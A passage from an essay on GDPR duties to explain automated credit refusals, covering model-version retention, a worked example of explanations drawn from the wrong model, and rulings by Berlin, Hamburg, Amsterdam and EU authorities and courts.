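The lender can reply that it also must be able to prove that it treated her lawfully, and that it may have to defend the refusal in court. These purposes justify keeping her record only for as long as national law allows her to bring a claim. At 3,200 refusals a month, a two-year limit means keeping about 77,000 records, compared with 384,000 if the lender kept them as long as its technical documentation.

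The lender can set different retention periods for different items. The weights of a boosted-tree model and the explanation code usually don't identify anyone, so the lender can keep them longer than the applicants' records. The reference group consists of real people, but the lender could replace them with invented applicants who have similar incomes and debts, provided it retests the explanations and makes the change before sending any letters. For the logs, the software company Flux Point Studios advises recording only what Article 12's purposes require and replacing names with codes where possible. If the lender follows this advice, it has to store the data for explanations separately and have a separate justification for keeping that data.

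Some models make this separation impossible. A tabular foundation model usually needs the table of past loans for every prediction, so keeping the March version would mean keeping the records of 60,000 borrowers. This is a good reason to leave such models out of the plan.

### An applicant refused in March who asks in June

An applicant with a monthly income of €2,100, debts of €14,000 and a permanent job applies in March. The system predicts a risk of 0.31 and refuses her. She asks for the reasons in June, after three more searches. The table shows what the March and June models predict from the same answers, with Shapley values for each answer's contribution.

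| | March model | June model |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk in the reference group | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Contribution of income | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Contribution of debts | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Contribution of employment | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Her predicted risk | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Her risk with debts of €9,000 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Her risk with an income of €2,400 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

An employee opens the applicant's file and clicks "explain". If the software always loads the newest model, the letter will state that her risk was 27%, that her income raised it most, and that she would have got the loan with an income of €2,400. All three are false for the March decision. The March model would still have refused her at that income, and the letter omits the effect of her debts.

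In *Dun & Bradstreet* the CJEU required an account of the procedure "actually applied", but the letter explains the June model, which the lender never used on her application. The error is hard to see from the letter because the June model also refuses her, low income is a believable reason, and the contributions add up. With monthly rebuilds, the same error would affect everyone who asks more than a month after the refusal.

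She also needs the June figures, because a new application would go through the current model. If she pays her debts down to €9,000 and applies again in June, the system will refuse her at 0.26. The letter should therefore explain the March decision first, then state that the lender has since changed its system and that the same reduction in debt might not lead to acceptance now. It can offer her a new assessment separately.

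### Detecting an explanation from the wrong model

Before sending a letter, the software should run the applicant's stored answers through the model it is about to explain and compare the result with the logged risk. In this case it would get 0.27 instead of the logged 0.31 and should block the letter. The comparison needs more than two decimal places, because different models can give the same rounded risk.

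Even an exact match does not prove the explanation is right, since the software could load the correct model with a newer reference group. The lender should therefore log checksums for the model, preparation code, explanation code and reference group with each decision, and compare them all when someone asks for reasons.

It should also test the whole process after every rebuild. Staff could pick 50 old refusals for which the old and new models give different main reasons, request explanations as if the applicants had asked, and check that each letter gives the old model's reason. A random sample would be a weaker test, because a letter based on the wrong model can still give the right reason when both models produce the same one.

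If the lender has already deleted the March model, it can try to rebuild it from the search log, the random seeds and the March data, then check the result against the risks it logged for the 3,200 people it refused that month. If the rebuilt model does not reproduce those risks, the lender should tell the applicant that it cannot reliably explain the decision and have a loan officer reassess her application. Doing so does not fulfil the duty to explain, but it is better than sending her the June model's reasons.

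## How authorities and courts have judged explanations so far

A letter that explained the June model instead of the March one would look convincing to the applicant. Authorities and courts have so far rejected explanations with more obvious faults. Companies sent general descriptions of their scoring, withheld the reasons as trade secrets, or relied on a human review that they could not prove.

### The Berlin bank that would not give its reasons

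A man with a good SCHUFA credit score and a high, regular income applied to a Berlin bank for a credit card. The bank's system collected his personal details, income and occupation, added information from outside sources, and rejected his application without giving a reason. When he questioned the result, the bank described its scoring method in general terms but would not tell him why it considered him a poor credit risk.

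According to BlnBDI's *Jahresbericht 2023*, the annual report of Berlin's data protection authority, the customer could not tell which data the refusal was based on or which criteria had counted against him, so he had no sensible way to contest it. The authority fined the bank €300,000. Its press release *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023* (2024) puts its fines on private organisations that year at €549,410, so this case made up more than half of the total.

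The authority found breaches of the GDPR's transparency principle, the right of access in Article 15 and the safeguards in Article 22(3). On Article 22(3), it reasoned that the customer could not contest the decision without knowing the reasons for it, whereas Wachter and colleagues had argued that the provision does not require an explanation. More than a year later, the CJEU applied an argument similar to the authority's to Article 15 in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

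The authority increased the fine because the bank had a high turnover and had deliberately designed its application and information process this way. It also reduced the fine because the bank admitted the breach, had already changed its process and promised further improvements.

BlnBDI also said that a bank must inform a refused applicant of the data it used, the factors in the decision, and the criteria for the refusal as they applied to that person. For the lender in the example, a list of three inputs would cover only the data.

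### The Hamburg fine and the wording that followed

The Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) dealt with a similar case two years later. A financial company had automatically refused several people's online credit card applications despite their good credit standing. When they asked why, the company's answers were too general for them to understand the decisions. The authority fined the company €492,000, according to HmbBfDI's press release of 30 September, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025).

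The 2025 annual report of Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, cites the CJEU's judgments on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet and distinguishes two duties. When a company collects the data, it must explain in understandable terms which criteria its system uses. If an applicant later asks, the company must also explain which factors were decisive in that person's case. A lender therefore can't answer a refused applicant by resending the notice from the application form.

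The report also explains that a refused credit card is serious enough to fall under Article 22 because people without a card often cannot book a hotel or rent a car. This reasoning could help the customers in the pending Universal Versand case.

During the proceedings, the company and the authority worked out new wording for refusals, which had to let applicants understand the decision while protecting the company's legitimate secrets. This is the closest any of these cases comes to an approved explanation, but the report does not reproduce the wording. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated.

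Both fines are far below the GDPR's maximum for breaches of people's rights, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2025), from a German law firm, compares the Hamburg case with a €2.7 million fine on another financial company, apparently the credit agency Experian in the Netherlands. A credit agency holds data on far more people than a single card issuer, so the amounts are hard to compare.

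The companies in Berlin and Hamburg accepted their fines, so no court tested the authorities' reasoning, which limits the weight of both decisions. In another case in the Hamburg report, a hospital employee challenged a fine for opening a colleague's patient file, and the local court dropped the proceedings because it did not consider the breach proven. A lender that contested a fine could likewise force the authority to prove exactly what was wrong with the lender's letters.

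### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

Drivers sued Uber and Ola in the Netherlands for information about their data, and the Amsterdam district court decided three cases in March 2021. According to *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), this was the first time a court had recognised a GDPR right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023, again in three judgments. Lomas (2023), in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*, reported that the court decided largely in the drivers' favour. However, the court rejected one driver's request.

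In the first case, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, notifying the drivers but not speaking to them first. They lost much of their income as a result. Uber argued that the decisions were not automated, because a risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after the software flagged possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the deactivation judgment, Uber failed to show that this work was much more than symbolic. The court had seen no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to after a temporary block before deciding their cases. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) also reports that the court rejected Uber's argument about human involvement.

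A lender that has loan officers review its refusals could also fail for lack of records. If an applicant disputes that an officer really reassessed her file, a description of the procedure will not be enough without the officer's notes.

The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data on which it had based the deactivations, in a form that let them check whether the data were accurate and the processing lawful. Such an order can give an applicant the reasons for a decision, which fines like those in Germany do not do by themselves.

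The drivers who sued Ola wanted information about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and how the company allocated journeys. Ola had already sent them digital files and copies of documents, but the court held that the company had wrongly refused the rest. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the judgment, the information must be complete enough for a person to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. Even a large amount of data does not meet that standard if the reasons are missing, so a lender could not meet it just by sending its applicant every field in her file.

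The third judgment concerned how Uber matched drivers with passengers, calculated prices in advance and determined average ratings, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* page on the case. Each such decision is small, but they happen many times a day. Drivers could argue that together these decisions determine their income and so affect them significantly, even if one missed journey does not.

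### Trade secrets, silence and abusive requests

Uber and Ola also argued that how their fraud detection worked was a trade secret, and that drivers could use the information to evade the checks. The second argument has some merit, because fraud detection works less well when fraudsters know the rules. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, the court found the companies' refusal to disclose the information disproportionate when weighed against the harm of unexplained dismissals and disciplinary measures.

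Uber lost because it had not justified withholding everything, but the court did not rule out withholding some information. A company that disclosed the main reasons and withheld only one detection threshold would be in a better position. Since *Dun & Bradstreet*, it would also have to submit the withheld information to the authority or court.

BlnBDI takes a similar position on other people's data in its account of a dispute about video recordings on trains. The company may not withhold all the information, but has to weigh the competing rights and, where possible, release the data in a way that protects the other people, for example by making them unrecognisable. If the lender's explanation relied on a comparison with past borrowers, the lender could therefore give totals or ranges without showing anyone's record.

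Authorities can more easily punish a company that does not answer at all. The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) fined a retailer €195,000 for repeatedly failing to answer within one month when people requested access, erasure or an end to advertising. The retailer did not hold the names and addresses because its service providers had sent the advertising, but the authority said it still had to reply and confirm that it held no data about the person. The case involved no automated decisions, but a lender that buys scores from an agency could make the same mistake by assuming that only the agency has to reply.

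A company may refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it has to prove this. In March 2026, in case C-526/24, the CJEU accepted that even a first request can be abusive. A man had subscribed to an optician's newsletter, asked for his data soon afterwards, and claimed compensation when the optician refused. To show abuse, the company must prove that the person made the request to create grounds for a claim, rather than to learn how the data was used and check that this was lawful.

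This judgment gives the lender little help against refused applicants. Someone who was turned down for a loan has an obvious reason to ask why, and her request does not become abusive because she is angry, has a lawyer or may sue. The lender might have a case against a person who files dozens of applications with invented incomes and demands compensation after each refusal. Even then, it would need evidence about that person, not just a general suspicion of people who ask for reasons.

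### Further cases in Austria

After the CJEU's ruling, CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet returned to the Vienna Administrative Court, which must decide exactly what the agency has to tell her.

Other Austrian complaints concern the same industry. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes accusations by noyb, a Vienna-based privacy organisation, against the credit agency CRIF. According to noyb, people often do not know that their data are used for credit scores, and the explanations of the scoring are often cursory. These are a campaign group's allegations, but they describe the same fault that the two German authorities punished.

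noyb also represented a person who complained in August 2024 about an automated decision involving the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. The complaint, which the Austrian Datenschutzbehörde (2025) has since decided, was directed at both companies. This is a sensible approach for anyone who cannot tell from outside whether the agency's score or the supplier's own rules led to the refusal.

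### Whether it mattered how the company built its model

The outcomes of these cases do not appear to have depended on how the companies built their models. The Berlin and Hamburg reports do not mention whether a person or an automated search designed the credit-card systems. The faults they describe would have been the same with a simple scorecard, because the applicants received no reasons specific to their cases.

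The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) expects companies that automate decisions to keep the resources to explain individual cases in a way that suits the recipient. A company that used an automated search to build its model would therefore struggle to argue that nobody can explain the results because nobody chose the model's design.

In a case about a Berlin fine on the housing company Deutsche Wohnen, the CJEU held in 2023 that authorities can fine a company directly, without proving that a manager breached a duty. The lender could therefore be fined even if its managers never looked inside the ensemble.

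### Explanations that are clear but false

None of the decisions described here punished a company for an explanation that was easy to understand but wrong. The people in Berlin, Hamburg and Amsterdam could see that they had not received proper reasons. CK had reason to be suspicious because the information she received did not fit the refusal.

When a lender sends everyone the same general text, any recipient can see the problem and complain. But when its software gives a plausible explanation of the wrong model, nothing warns the recipient that the explanation is false, so an authority that relies on complaints will probably never hear about the error.

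False explanations can be unlawful despite the absence of such cases, since a letter about the wrong model does not meet the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard. It is harder to decide how wrong an explanation has to be to breach that standard. If two accepted attribution methods disagree about whether debts or income mattered more, a court may hesitate to call either answer false. But if a letter states that the applicant would have got the loan with debts of €9,000, the authority can check this by having the lender run that figure through the stored model. An early case about a false explanation is therefore more likely to concern such a statement, or a wrong list of inputs, than the order of two reasons.

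In its reasons for the fine, the Berlin authority counted the deliberate design of the bank's process against the bank, which suggests how it might treat such an error. A lender that tested its letters and missed one fault could argue that the error was unintentional much more easily than a lender that had never checked whether its explanations matched its model.

### A checklist for reviewing a reply

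Someone at the lender should read each reply, or at least a regular sample, before it goes out. The last column shows where the question comes from.

| Question | Warning sign | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Will the reply arrive within a month? | The lender is waiting for the credit agency to answer | Hamburg retailer |
| Does it state whether a person took part, and can the lender prove it? | "Our team reviewed your application", with no notes on file | Uber |
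| Does it list the applicant's data, including data from outside sources? | "Information from various sources" | Berlin bank |
| Does it give the reasons for this refusal? | The same text would fit the next applicant | Berlin and Hamburg |
| Does it deal with facts that seem to contradict the refusal? | The applicant has a good credit score and the reply ignores it | Berlin and Hamburg |
| If the lender withholds something, has it explained why and disclosed the rest? | "Our scoring is a trade secret" | Uber and Ola |
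| Can the applicant tell how to correct data or contest the decision? | No contact, or only a link to the privacy notice | Article 22(3) GDPR |
| Has someone checked the reasons against the model that made the decision? | Nobody knows which version the software explained | *Dun & Bradstreet* |

A reviewer could apply these questions to the following invented reply:

> Thank you for your enquiry. We assess applications with a recognised statistical method that takes into account your income, debts, employment and other factors. Unfortunately, your application did not reach the required score. We cannot provide further details for reasons of confidentiality.

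The reviewer should return this text to the lender, even though it could go out the same day and every sentence might be true. It would fit all 3,200 people whom the lender refuses in a month, "other factors" could refer to any input, and the lender gives no reason in the last sentence for withholding everything else. The reviewer should ask for the applicant's own figures, the main reason for her refusal and the name of someone who can review the decision.
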